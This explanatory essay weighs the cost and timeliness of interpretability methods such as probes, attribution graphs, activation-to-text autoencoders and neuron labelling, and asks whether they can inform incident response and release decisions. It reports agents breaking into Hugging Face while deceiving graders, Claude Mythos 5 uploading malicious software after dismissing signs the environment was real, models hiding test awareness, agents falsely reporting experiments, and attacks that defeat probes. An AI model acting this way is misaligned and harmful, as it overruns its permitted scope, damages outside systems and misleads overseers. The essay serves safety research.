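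A researcher who thinks a concept can't be put into words would also need to show that a second network can learn it from a set of examples, while people with the same examples, plenty of time, plots and software still can't predict where it will appear. She should also track how much predictions based on a description improve as the description gets longer. If 40 words do better than 20, and 80 better than 40, the concept just takes many words to describe. If the scores level off far below the second network's, it becomes reasonable to suspect that words can't capture the concept.

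The AlphaZero study's nearest candidates for concepts people can't learn are the five that a student network learned but on which the grandmasters didn't improve. They are poor evidence, because each was tested on only one player, with limited study time and about four puzzles before and after. A failure also shows only that the people who tried didn't learn the concept. Proving that nobody could learn it would require showing that it has no short description, and mathematicians have established that no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary pattern.

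A concept that takes very long to put into words may be no more useful to a rejected loan applicant than one that can't be put into words at all. If the consideration behind her refusal takes ten thousand words to state, stating it doesn't give her a reason she can understand and contest. The bank could instead show her similar applications that the model refused and nearly identical ones it approved, and let her look for the difference.

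## How much work a translation takes

Checking whether a model's activations contain one known concept takes a few days of work and almost no computing. Explaining one answer takes an expert several hours, and most attempts fail. Nobody has yet produced a full account of a large model. Producing one could cost anywhere from a few thousand dollars to more than training the model did, depending on what counts as a full account.

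### Checking for one concept

A probe on Llama-3.1-8B multiplies the 4,096 numbers in an activation by 4,096 weights and adds up the results. The model uses most of its 8 billion parameters for every token, so the probe adds about one part in two million to the computation. A thousand probes would add only about 0.05%. Training a probe also takes little computation, since the model processes each labelled example once and an ordinary computer then fits the weights in minutes.

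Preparing the examples takes more work. If a person needs thirty seconds to label one, 2,000 examples take about 17 hours. A language model can do the labelling, but a person still has to check a sample, and the examples have to resemble the text the probe will be used on. Google DeepMind ran into this last problem with probes meant to detect attempts to use its Gemini models for hacking. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that existing designs performed poorly when inputs were much longer than the training examples. They had to develop new designs before probes were suitable for the public versions of Gemini.

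Developers often combine probes with a check that takes more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking requests for dangerous information, which uses probes alongside separate classifier models. A first stage that takes little computing screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that takes more. The system needs a fortieth of the computing of a single large classifier that reads every exchange, and it refuses 0.05% of production traffic. Goodfire's Dan Balsam told Cognitive Revolution that probe-based guardrails are already standard practice at the leading laboratories.

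Human work can grow with traffic even when the amount of computing barely does. On a service with ten million exchanges a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals a day. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take 167 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 21 people. A bank with a few hundred loan applications a day wouldn't have this problem.

### Explaining one answer

When Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, it put a figure on the labour of reading them. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits, even on prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If "a few hours" means three, the labour per successful explanation is

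$$\frac{3 \text{ hours}}{0.25} = 12 \text{ hours}$$

This assumes that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one. An expert might give up early on a hopeless graph or spend a whole day on one that looks promising.

For the bank's one applicant, three hours of work gives about a one-in-four chance of an explanation, and another three hours on the same application would probably run into the same error nodes. An expert studying 1,000 refusals for the bank would need 3,000 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work, and would explain around 250 of them. These would probably be the simpler cases, so they wouldn't be a fair sample of how the model decides.

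She could also need much more than three hours. A 400-token application is roughly ten times as long as the prompts Anthropic had in mind. If reading time grew in proportion to length, the application would take 30 hours and a 10,000-token transcript would take 750 hours. Reading time could grow more slowly, because pruning removes most of a graph, or faster, because the number of possible connections between features grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic wrote that handling the thousands of words in a modern chain of thought would require improving both the method and how people make sense of its results, perhaps with help from AI.

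Some cases are much easier, though an investigator can't know in advance which ones. Balsam described one to Cognitive Revolution in which models consistently say that a person who has had four drinks should drive home if everyone else has had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced the answer to a single neuron whose activity rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Turning the neuron up corrected the answer and, according to Balsam, changed nothing else.

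Attribution graphs also need computing, most of it to train the cross-layer transcoder that stands in for the neurons. A transcoder can be far larger than the model it explains. Suppose a team wants 10 million features for Llama-3.1-8B, as many as Anthropic used for its small 18-layer model. Each feature needs 4,096 weights to read an activation and another 4,096 for every layer it can write to. With 32 layers, a feature can write to 16.5 of them on average, so the total is

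$$10^7 \times 4{,}096 \times (1 + 16.5) \approx 717 \text{ billion}$$

That is about ninety times as many parameters as Llama has. At two bytes each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100s, the Nvidia chips many laboratories use to train their models. Training takes several times more memory. If each feature could write only to its own layer, 82 billion weights would be enough, but the graphs would then contain long chains like the seven "Copenhagen" features. The team has to train the transcoder only once and can use it for every later question about the same model. Graphs built from the model's own neurons don't require training a transcoder.

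### Reading activations as text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces much of the expert's work with computing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a reference figure for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. The reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100s each:

$$1.5 \times 24 \times 16 = 576 \text{ chip-hours}$$

The 576 chip-hours of training cost about $1,440 at an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, and raised the fraction of variance explained (FVE) from 0.38 to 0.71. The warm start costs extra because Claude has to write the summaries and both models need training. FVE grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so another 576 chip-hours would add only as much as the second half of the first 576 did.

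An NLA works on only one layer, and an investigator may not know which layer she needs. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, so training an NLA for every fourth layer would take about 8,600 chip-hours.

An activation oracle can take less work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared oracles that started from a trained NLA with oracles first trained to reproduce the tokens that came before an activation. The second kind was simpler to train, needed less computing and often did about as well. On one test, however, oracles trained on two or three million such examples tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question.

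Running an NLA takes a lot of computation because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer produces 5 million tokens, while describing 50 sampled tokens produces 25,000. Reading the longer version would take 250 hours, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens per transcript when they measured awareness of being tested. Sampling more tokens catches more real cases, but it also gives the judge model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose, as before, that a real suspicion shows up at 1% of a transcript's tokens and that the judge always recognises it, but also wrongly flags one description in a thousand:

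| Tokens described | Tokens of text written | Time for a person to read it | Real suspicions missed | Innocent transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25,000 | 1¼ hours | 60% | 5% |
| 300 | 150,000 | 7½ hours | 5% | 26% |
| All 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 250 hours | 0% | Nearly 100% |

Generating more descriptions therefore doesn't help without a stricter rule, such as requiring several flagged descriptions close together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that describing every token of a transcript becomes impractical above roughly ten thousand tokens. They also consider it infeasible to run an NLA on every token while training a model with reinforcement learning, but think sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or probes might need little enough compute for that.

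The judge model does most of the reading, but people have to build and check the judge. For awareness of being tested, the hard part was separating descriptions that mention a test from those that only mention an exam-like format. For example, "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, and "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two researchers then graded 186 descriptions by hand, which took each of them between four and five hours if they read every description in full. For the audit of the model that recommended chocolate, two researchers graded 22 whole reports, adjusted the judge's instructions until its grades matched theirs, and then froze the instructions. Looking for something else requires a new judge and another round of grading.

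An NLA would produce about 200,000 tokens of descriptions for the loan applicant's 400-token application, which would take ten hours to read. Testing an idea from those descriptions by changing her address and running the model again takes seconds, far less time than any other step in the investigation.

### Describing the whole model

In some of the first studies of neurons in language models, people examined the neurons one at a time. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers found neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets and negation. This method is practical for finding a few interesting examples but slow for a whole model. At an assumed five minutes per neuron, one person would need 25,600 hours, or about 13 working years, to examine the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles (the positive and negative sides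 of its neurons), which would take around 137 working years at the same rate.

Machines can now do this for very little money. Juang, Paulo and colleagues (2024), at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, estimated the cost of labelling 1.5 million SAE features from GPT-2 in *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features*:

| Method | 1.5 million features | Per million features |
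|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods, with Claude | about $200,000 | about $133,000 |
| New method, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $8,500 | about $5,700 |
| New method, with Llama 3.1 | $1,300 | about $870 |

Much of the saving comes from scoring labels differently. Earlier methods had a model predict a feature's activity on each token in turn. In the newer method, a model is given several passages at once and picks out those the label fits. If neurons cost as much to label as features, labeling every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost between $270 and $1,700.

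Many of the labels bought at these prices are poor. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that only about one in 59 of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL predicted its neuron's activity well, so a label that good cost about 59 times as much as an average one. Newer models write better labels, so this multiple has certainly fallen.

How much work people have to do depends on what the labels are for. A person can estimate the labels' average quality by checking 500 of them at random, which takes about 42 hours whether the model has a hundred thousand neurons or a hundred million. But she can't learn from the sample which of the other labels are wrong. If 90% of the labels for Qwen3-32B were right, about 330,000 would be wrong, so an auditor would have to check every label that her conclusion depends on.

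If the features come from a second network, such as an SAE, somebody has to train that network as well as label its features. In May 2024 Anthropic published SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million features. *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, its summary for general readers, called finding the full set of features with the same methods cost-prohibitive, because it would take far more computing than training the model did. Rare concepts make the full set so large. Anthropic's researchers estimated that an SAE needs around a billion features before a concept that appears once in a billion tokens gets its own. For instance, Claude 3 Sonnet could name every borough of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

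Since then, labels have become cheap, and more researchers think the model's own neurons may be interpretable enough to make a second network unnecessary. In his essay, Cammarata also argues that interpretability can improve as a by-product of ordinary engineering. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1. With the same size and training data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had made for different reasons, he now finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If he is right, the expense that Anthropic called prohibitive no longer applies. Neel Nanda and others who think Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely would expect some of that expense to remain, because researchers would still have to sort out neurons with several meanings.

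A bank usually doesn't need a description of every neuron. It wants to know how often an applicant's address decides the outcome, and it can estimate this from a sample of cases. If a consideration made no difference in 300 randomly chosen applications, the bank can be 95% confident that it matters in fewer than about 1% of them. The price of 300 cases depends enormously on the method:

- With attribution graphs at 12 hours per success, 300 explained cases take 3,600 hours, or nearly two years, and the successes aren't a random sample.
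- With an NLA and 50 sampled tokens per case, they take 7.5 million tokens of text and a judge that somebody has checked.
- Changing the address and running the model again takes 600 short runs, which a computer can finish in minutes, but only if the bank already suspects the address.

### What makes the bill grow

An investigation gets more expensive with a larger model, a longer transcript or a longer list of behaviours to check, but not to the same degree for every method:

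| Method | Larger model | Longer transcript | More behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | A few more weights | One small calculation per token | New labelled examples for each |
| Attribution graph | A larger transcoder, or more neurons to trace | A larger graph, with more hours to read it | New graphs for each |
| NLA | Two larger models to train | About 500 tokens of text per extra token | The same descriptions, but a new judge for each |
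| Neuron labels | More neurons to label | No extra labels | The same labels, but a new search for the neurons that matter |

Barez and colleagues worry that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow. Cammarata, quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, argues the opposite. He writes that understanding a network gets easier "as the map fills in", which is why he compares it to a jigsaw puzzle. On this view, understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that people care about most.

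Labelling every neuron in a network would take much less time if the work sped up as more neurons were labelled. Suppose each doubling of the number of labelled neurons cut the time for the next one by a tenth. A person who spent five minutes on the first neuron of GPT-2 XL would then finish all 307,200 in about 4,400 hours, compared with 25,600 hours at a constant five minutes each. Industrial processes often show similar speedups, so the idea is plausible.

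This may not hold to the end. A wrongly placed jigsaw piece soon stops fitting, but a vague label fits almost any neighbour, so a mistake could spread through the explanations built on it. The neurons left until last may also be the hardest. Cammarata's own audit leaves 2 to 4% of poles unexplained, and time spent on those could cancel the time saved on the rest. Labels for single neurons also explain little about combinations, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 100 billion possible pairs of neurons. Hindustan Times considers it too early to tell whether the approach will scale to the millions of neurons in the most capable models.

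According to *Media Monitor (2026)*, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. It's not obvious how one would measure a percentage of understanding, but if Hilton's figure is even roughly right, researchers have at least 10,000 times as much work ahead of them as behind them. Nobody will complete an account of a whole model unless each neuron takes less work than it does today. Goodfire could provide good evidence of whether the work per neuron is falling by publishing how long its people and agents spent on each successive batch of neurons, along with the labels' scores on new text.

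### What the proofs rule out

Mathematicians have shown that, for some versions of the work, no method is fast in every case. Suppose an investigator wants the smallest group of neurons that can produce the model's answer on one input by itself. Yavuz could test every combination of 12 neurons because there are only 4,096. With 40 neurons there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take 35 years to test at a thousand per second. Llama-3.1-8B has about $10^{50}$ groups of ten neurons.

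*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many of these searches are NP-hard. For problems of this kind, the running time of all known methods, including those cleverer than trying every group, explodes as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe this is unavoidable. Several relaxed versions of the searches are also hard, including some that accept an approximately smallest group. The proofs concern plain networks of neurons without attention, but adding attention doesn't make the general problem easier.

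A claim about all inputs, such as "The model never refuses an applicant because of her address," is even harder to verify. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that, for networks whose neurons replace negative sums with zero, it is NP-complete to determine whether even simple properties hold for every input in a given range.

These results are about the worst case. A proof that no fast method works on every possible network doesn't rule out one that works on the networks training produces, which may be much more orderly. Engineers routinely solve large NP-hard scheduling problems because the ones they meet in practice have structure. Even in the worst case, an investigator who already has a candidate group of neurons can test whether it is enough on one input by running the model once with the other neurons silenced.

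Adolfi and colleagues show that the investigator can quickly find a group that is sufficient and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, though the group may not be small. She puts the neurons in any order and silences the first half. If the answer stays the same, she silences more of them, and if it changes, she silences fewer. She halves the range each time until she finds the exact neuron whose silencing changes the answer, then keeps that neuron and all those after it. This takes about 19 runs for the 459,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. But the group might contain 200,000 neurons, which explains nothing to an applicant, and it is much harder to find an account that is both correct and short.

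The proofs also don't show how good approximate methods such as attribution graphs are. An investigator who uses one has no guarantee that her explanation is the smallest, and she needs experiments to find out whether it is true.

### How much agents can take over

Agents built on language models can already do much of this work. Goodfire sells one, Silico, for $1,000 a month. According to Cognitive Revolution, the fee covers five to ten autonomous experiments a week, or about $23 to $46 each, and Goodfire says it isn't making significant money at that price. The podcast's host compared this with a study that put the cost of AI at about 3% of the human cost, which would make Silico notionally equivalent to a researcher paid $30,000 a month. That comparison assumes Silico's experiments are as good as the researcher's, and there is no measurement of this in the podcast. Goodfire does report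 that in a one-day internal competition, its staff used Silico to build classifiers for dangerous proteins and to remove half of the parameters from some models without loss of performance, both of which are tasks that a program can score.

Explanations have no such score. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that progress on automating interpretability is likely, but says its argument depends crucially on being able to verify results automatically. It warns that simple automation may help only with safety problems whose goals people can specify well. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a system of agents that evaluates other agents' research. The system checks whether the work followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same result when rerun, and whether the findings extend to new cases. Agents sometimes claimed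 to have run ablation studies, which remove part of a network to see what changes, when their code showed that they hadn't. The talk concludes that automation won't advance the field unless evaluation becomes at least partly automatic, and that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the evaluating agents.

Whether an agent saves labour therefore depends on how often it is right and how long it takes a person to find out. If a share $p$ of its reports is correct and checking one takes $c$ hours, each correct finding costs

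$$\frac{c}{p} \text{ hours}$$

of human time, provided the check always gives the right verdict. In the audit of the chocolate-recommending model, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15% of runs. At 13%, an hour per check makes nearly eight hours per correct finding. That beats the 12 hours for an attribution graph, though the tasks are different. If checking took two hours, the agent would lose.

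Running many agents raises the chance that at least one of them is right. With a 13% success rate and independent runs, 22 runs give a 95% chance of at least one success. The person in charge then has 22 reports, about 19 of them wrong, with nothing to show which are right. Anthropic tried combining such reports automatically. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had agents audit the same model with a different set of tools. A single agent found the hidden aim in 13% of runs, and a system that merged many agents' findings found it in 42%. The improvement took almost no human time, but the merged report was still wrong more often than right.

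People also have to decide where agents should look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave some agents all of the chocolate model's training data and others only the data from its first stage, which contained the invented Oxford study. The agents with less data did better; the others seemed to assume that the fault came from the later training and mostly searched there. A person who knew to question that assumption could have corrected the agents in one sentence.

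Balsam wants users of Silico to feel like a professor in charge of a hundred graduate students. He thinks the skills worth learning now are entering an unfamiliar field quickly, telling signal from noise, and knowing when to push back on an agent. In this comparison, the work shifts to checking results. If each student delivered one result a day and the professor spent fifteen minutes on each, checking a day's results would take 25 hours.

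## Whether the translation can arrive in time

Whether a method is too slow depends on the decision it informs. A bank can delay a loan decision for a week while an expert reads an attribution graph, but nobody can delay every action of an AI agent that long. People have seconds to decide whether a running agent may take its next action, hours or days to respond to an incident, weeks to decide whether to release a model, and perhaps a few years to understand AI systems before far more capable ones exist.

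### Before the next action

An agent reasons, sends a command to a tool, reads the result and reasons again. Anthropic has reviewed four incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during security tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. The runs took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the one by Claude Mythos 5 contains 1,881 actions. If its length was in that range, the model acted on average once every 19 to 65 seconds.

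A probe easily fits into that gap because it uses activations the model has already computed. An NLA nearly fits, since it would take ten seconds to write a description of about 500 tokens at an assumed 50 tokens per second, and several copies could describe several tokens at once. A person is too slow, because reading one description takes a minute and a half.

People could review alerts as a third stage of Anthropic's two-stage system for blocking dangerous requests, but with agents the number of alerts becomes a problem. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of actions and the second model dismisses nine out of ten of those flags, a run of 1,881 actions sends about two false alerts to a person. A thousand such runs send about 1,900. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes roughly 160 hours.

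The explanation can come later if the system stops the agent first. Under rules that OpenAI adopted after its own agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, staff who receive a severe alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent as fast as Mythos 5 would take between 28 and 94 actions in that time, so it is safer to pause the agent as soon as the alert arrives and investigate afterwards. A bank can likewise hold back a refusal letter until the explanation is ready, but pausing is much less attractive when the agent is balancing a power grid.

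A probe also needs a concept to look for. A probe for "hacking" would read high throughout a security test because hacking is the task. The useful concept would be "this target is outside the exercise", and training a probe for it takes examples of agents leaving their exercise. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) argues for using probes as sensors on running models, and Henry builds such probes himself. He acknowledges that his probes detect concepts rather than intentions, and that he hasn't shown they work on agents that know somebody is reading their activations. He cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though the attackers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

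So far, most of the published successes in monitoring agents' actions come from monitors that read text. OpenAI has a second model that inspects risky commands before they take effect. OpenAI ran it on transcripts from the July break-in and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents, and that the classifiers in its coding product would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

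But a monitor that read the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, the one that worries Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor concluded that no real harm was occurring. A probe would have done better only if the model's activations represented the danger that Mythos 5 dismissed in writing.

### During an incident

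The July break-in happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team at OpenAI notices agents reaching the internet without permission |
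| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a security evaluation and advise that stopping the run isn't required |
| 5 July | Another alert; staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and they take it offline |
| 7 July | Security evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
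| 19 July | Another alert; staff begin stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
| 29 July | The outside researchers begin work at OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the on-call staff had a signal and knew which evaluation it came from, but misjudged what it meant. On 19 July they acted within hours. A translation of the agents' activity could have helped in June only if it had changed the staff's judgement.

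The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, often many millions of tokens each, and the messages the agents had exchanged. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI, which also raised their limit to 400 million tokens a minute.

Nobody could read that much text in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a lot of data for an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. Sol had taken part in the break-in, and METR could not rule out that it had presented a misleading picture. METR also found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all were small.

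These are good reasons to want evidence from the activations, but the researchers couldn't collect any from the main model, an internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it four days before they arrived. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them in either. This suggests that neither report relied on the models' internals, though someone at OpenAI could have looked and not published the result.

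Containing the model conflicted with reading its activations, because getting activations for an old transcript requires running the model on it again. OpenAI could have done this inside a locked-down system, or recorded a sample of activations during the original runs. The other 5% of agents ran on Sol, which was still in use, so OpenAI could have examined their activations at any time.

Suppose the investigators had been able to sample 50 activations from each transcript and describe them with an NLA:

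$$1{,}300 \times 50 \times 500 = 32.5 \text{ million tokens}$$

At an assumed $25 per million tokens, writing the descriptions would cost about $810, or 0.2% of what METR's analysis used. Reading them would take a person about 1,600 hours, so a judge model would have to do it. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, people would have to check about 65 false alarms, which would take an afternoon.

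Writing the descriptions is a small part of the computation. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, the model would have to reprocess 3.9 billion tokens to reproduce the activations, 120 times as many as the NLA writes. Someone would also have to train the NLA, which took a day and a half for the much smaller Gemma-3-27B.

Fifty random tokens would also be a poor sample of three million. If the revealing passage were 1,000 tokens long, the sample would have less than a 2% chance of including any of it. Investigators would do better to find the suspicious actions in the text and describe the activations just before them. That is hardly feasible within days unless the NLA already exists.

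OpenAI states that its current monitor of written reasoning, had it been running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents openly described their attempts to deceive the automated graders in their written reasoning. The relevant activity also began on 8 July, about three days before the break-in, so the monitor could have given a day's warning without being especially quick.

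The claim's weakest point is that OpenAI already knew what to look for when it tested the monitor. It acknowledges that hindsight helped it find this kind of behaviour in old transcripts. The claim also omits how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published before OpenAI's report, Küsters objects that detecting something in one transcript is different from raising useful alerts across millions. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in a thousand, a million runs produce a thousand false alerts, and the staff had already dismissed a correct alert on 27 June. The promised day would have been useful only if staff had also followed the new rule to pause whatever they can't explain.

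Investigators did have internal readings for Anthropic's incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic attributed three of the attacks to Claude's belief that its targets were part of a simulation, based on what the models had written in their reasoning. At least a month later it withdrew that account, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

For the new assessment, Anthropic used NLAs and the T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. The Mythos 5 results "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

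Experiments that changed only the text gave stronger evidence against the first account. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said that about 1% of them did. Anthropic also restarted the model just before it committed to uploading a malicious software package. Hints that the internet was real made the model acknowledge the possibility more often but didn't stop the upload. When a line stated that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

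These results partly explain a single case. The model could recognise the evidence, and only unambiguous evidence made a difference. Anthropic still trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more than interpretability results, because researchers have the most experience with those two sources. But both depend on the model reporting its reasons honestly, and the investigation had given Anthropic cause to doubt that Mythos 5 did.

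Finding the incidents took longer than explaining them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and was discovered in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, first with a simple scan for signs of internet access and then by having Claude review the 9.2 million the scan had flagged. Nobody can translate the activations behind an action until they know it happened. The law doesn't necessarily set a deadline. Küsters thinks the European Union's AI Act probably didn't require a report of the Hugging Face break-in, because it exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

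### Before a release

A developer preparing to release a model has weeks to study it and can choose which transcripts to examine. Five experts working for four weeks have 800 hours. If each successful attribution graph takes twelve hours, they could explain about 67 outputs, which is enough for the strangest ones. NLAs with a judge can cover thousands of transcripts in the same period if the NLA is already trained. The developer could train it on an early version of the model, since Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA keeps working after the model is lightly retrained.

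Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest success so far for reading a model's internal activity. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the Russian replies to faulty training examples while the model was still in early versions, when the developer could correct the data. They also found that the model recognised some tests without saying so, which affects how far its good behaviour on those tests can be trusted.

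The audit of Claude Mythos Preview added the forbidden-macro case, in which NLAs suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader without saying so. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reports that this model appeared even more aware of being tested than Opus 4.6. A release team therefore needs to know whether this awareness changes what the model does, which the audit of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested.

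Henry summarises an experiment from Anthropic's system card, the report that a developer publishes alongside a model. Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, and in more than 80 it wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers then steered the model away from directions in its activations that they thought represented this suspicion. They found some of these directions by comparing its activations on sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The suspicion became less common, and with some directions the harmful action appeared in up to 8 or 9% of cases. Most settings gave between 0 and 5%, and random directions had no such effect.

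Zero out of 100 is by itself compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The steered results suggest the rate could be higher among users who don't look like testers, but the worst result was still below the previous model's rate of roughly 11% without steering. Anthropic concluded that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. For a release decision, the experiment replaced a perfect score with a range of a few per cent, which is about as much as it could be expected to do.

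These methods can only examine situations that somebody has thought to test. Anthropic states that its audit before the release of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as the incidents. The audit included no security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. An NLA can describe the model's activations in every transcript of an audit and still miss how the model would react to an exercise the audit leaves out.

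Anthropic has since added such tests. In a replica of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right, but nobody can be sure that they would recognise a real system.

Later system cards make the need for internal readings more urgent, but they don't show that the readings can meet it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites two of them. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Audits that rely mainly on what models write are therefore getting weaker with each release. A developer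 that starts building tools to read a model's internal activity only when the model is ready for release probably won't have enough time.

### Before far more capable systems exist

In "The Urgency of Interpretability" (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He saw this as a race because he thought AI systems equivalent to a country of geniuses might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

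One way to measure the other side of the race is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put its doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, gave roughly four months. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, a delay of $t$ months multiplies the length of the tasks by $2^{t/d}$. For a delay of one year at four months per doubling, this is

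$$2^{12/4} = 8$$

If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, an interpretability method that arrives a year late would be applied to agents doing tasks eight times longer. If it doubles every 89 days, the tasks would be 17 times longer. Between Amodei's essay and the end of 2027 there are 32 months, enough for eight doublings at the slower rate, which makes tasks 256 times longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model when he wrote the essay, had a horizon of about an hour, so the same trend leads to tasks of more than six working weeks. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the later part of this trend is an extrapolation.

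The comparison also depends on a model with an eight times longer horizon being eight times harder to explain. That may be roughly right when someone has to read the whole transcript, because longer tasks produce longer transcripts. It is too pessimistic for probes and neuron labels, because a model doesn't need eight times as many neurons to work for eight times as long. Capability growth is therefore mostly a problem for methods that take more work as transcripts get longer.

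Even so, the target looks unlikely to be met. Anthropic's audits missed the misbehaviour of Mythos 5 in 2026, and agents with an NLA found a planted goal in at most 15% of runs. It's also unclear how anyone would confirm success, since checking for "most problems" would require a list of all the problems.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term programme of fully understanding networks and now prioritises work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Counted from his December 2026 update, that window ends in mid-2028. In "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve themselves. He called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation.

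Some researchers think even less time is left. Henry quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a "material risk" within 6 to 18 months of AI systems that might win a conflict with humanity. Christiano added that his figures don't come from a model, and that developers privately hold the evidence needed for a better forecast. If he is right, work that needs 18 months to produce results may come too late.

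### What might make up the time

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered its aims a year before Anthropic's did. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Smith, Neel Nanda and six other members of the team, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. The team picks problems where its skills give it an advantage and measures progress by experiment. Henry quotes its judgement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought, all of which were present in the Hugging Face break-in.

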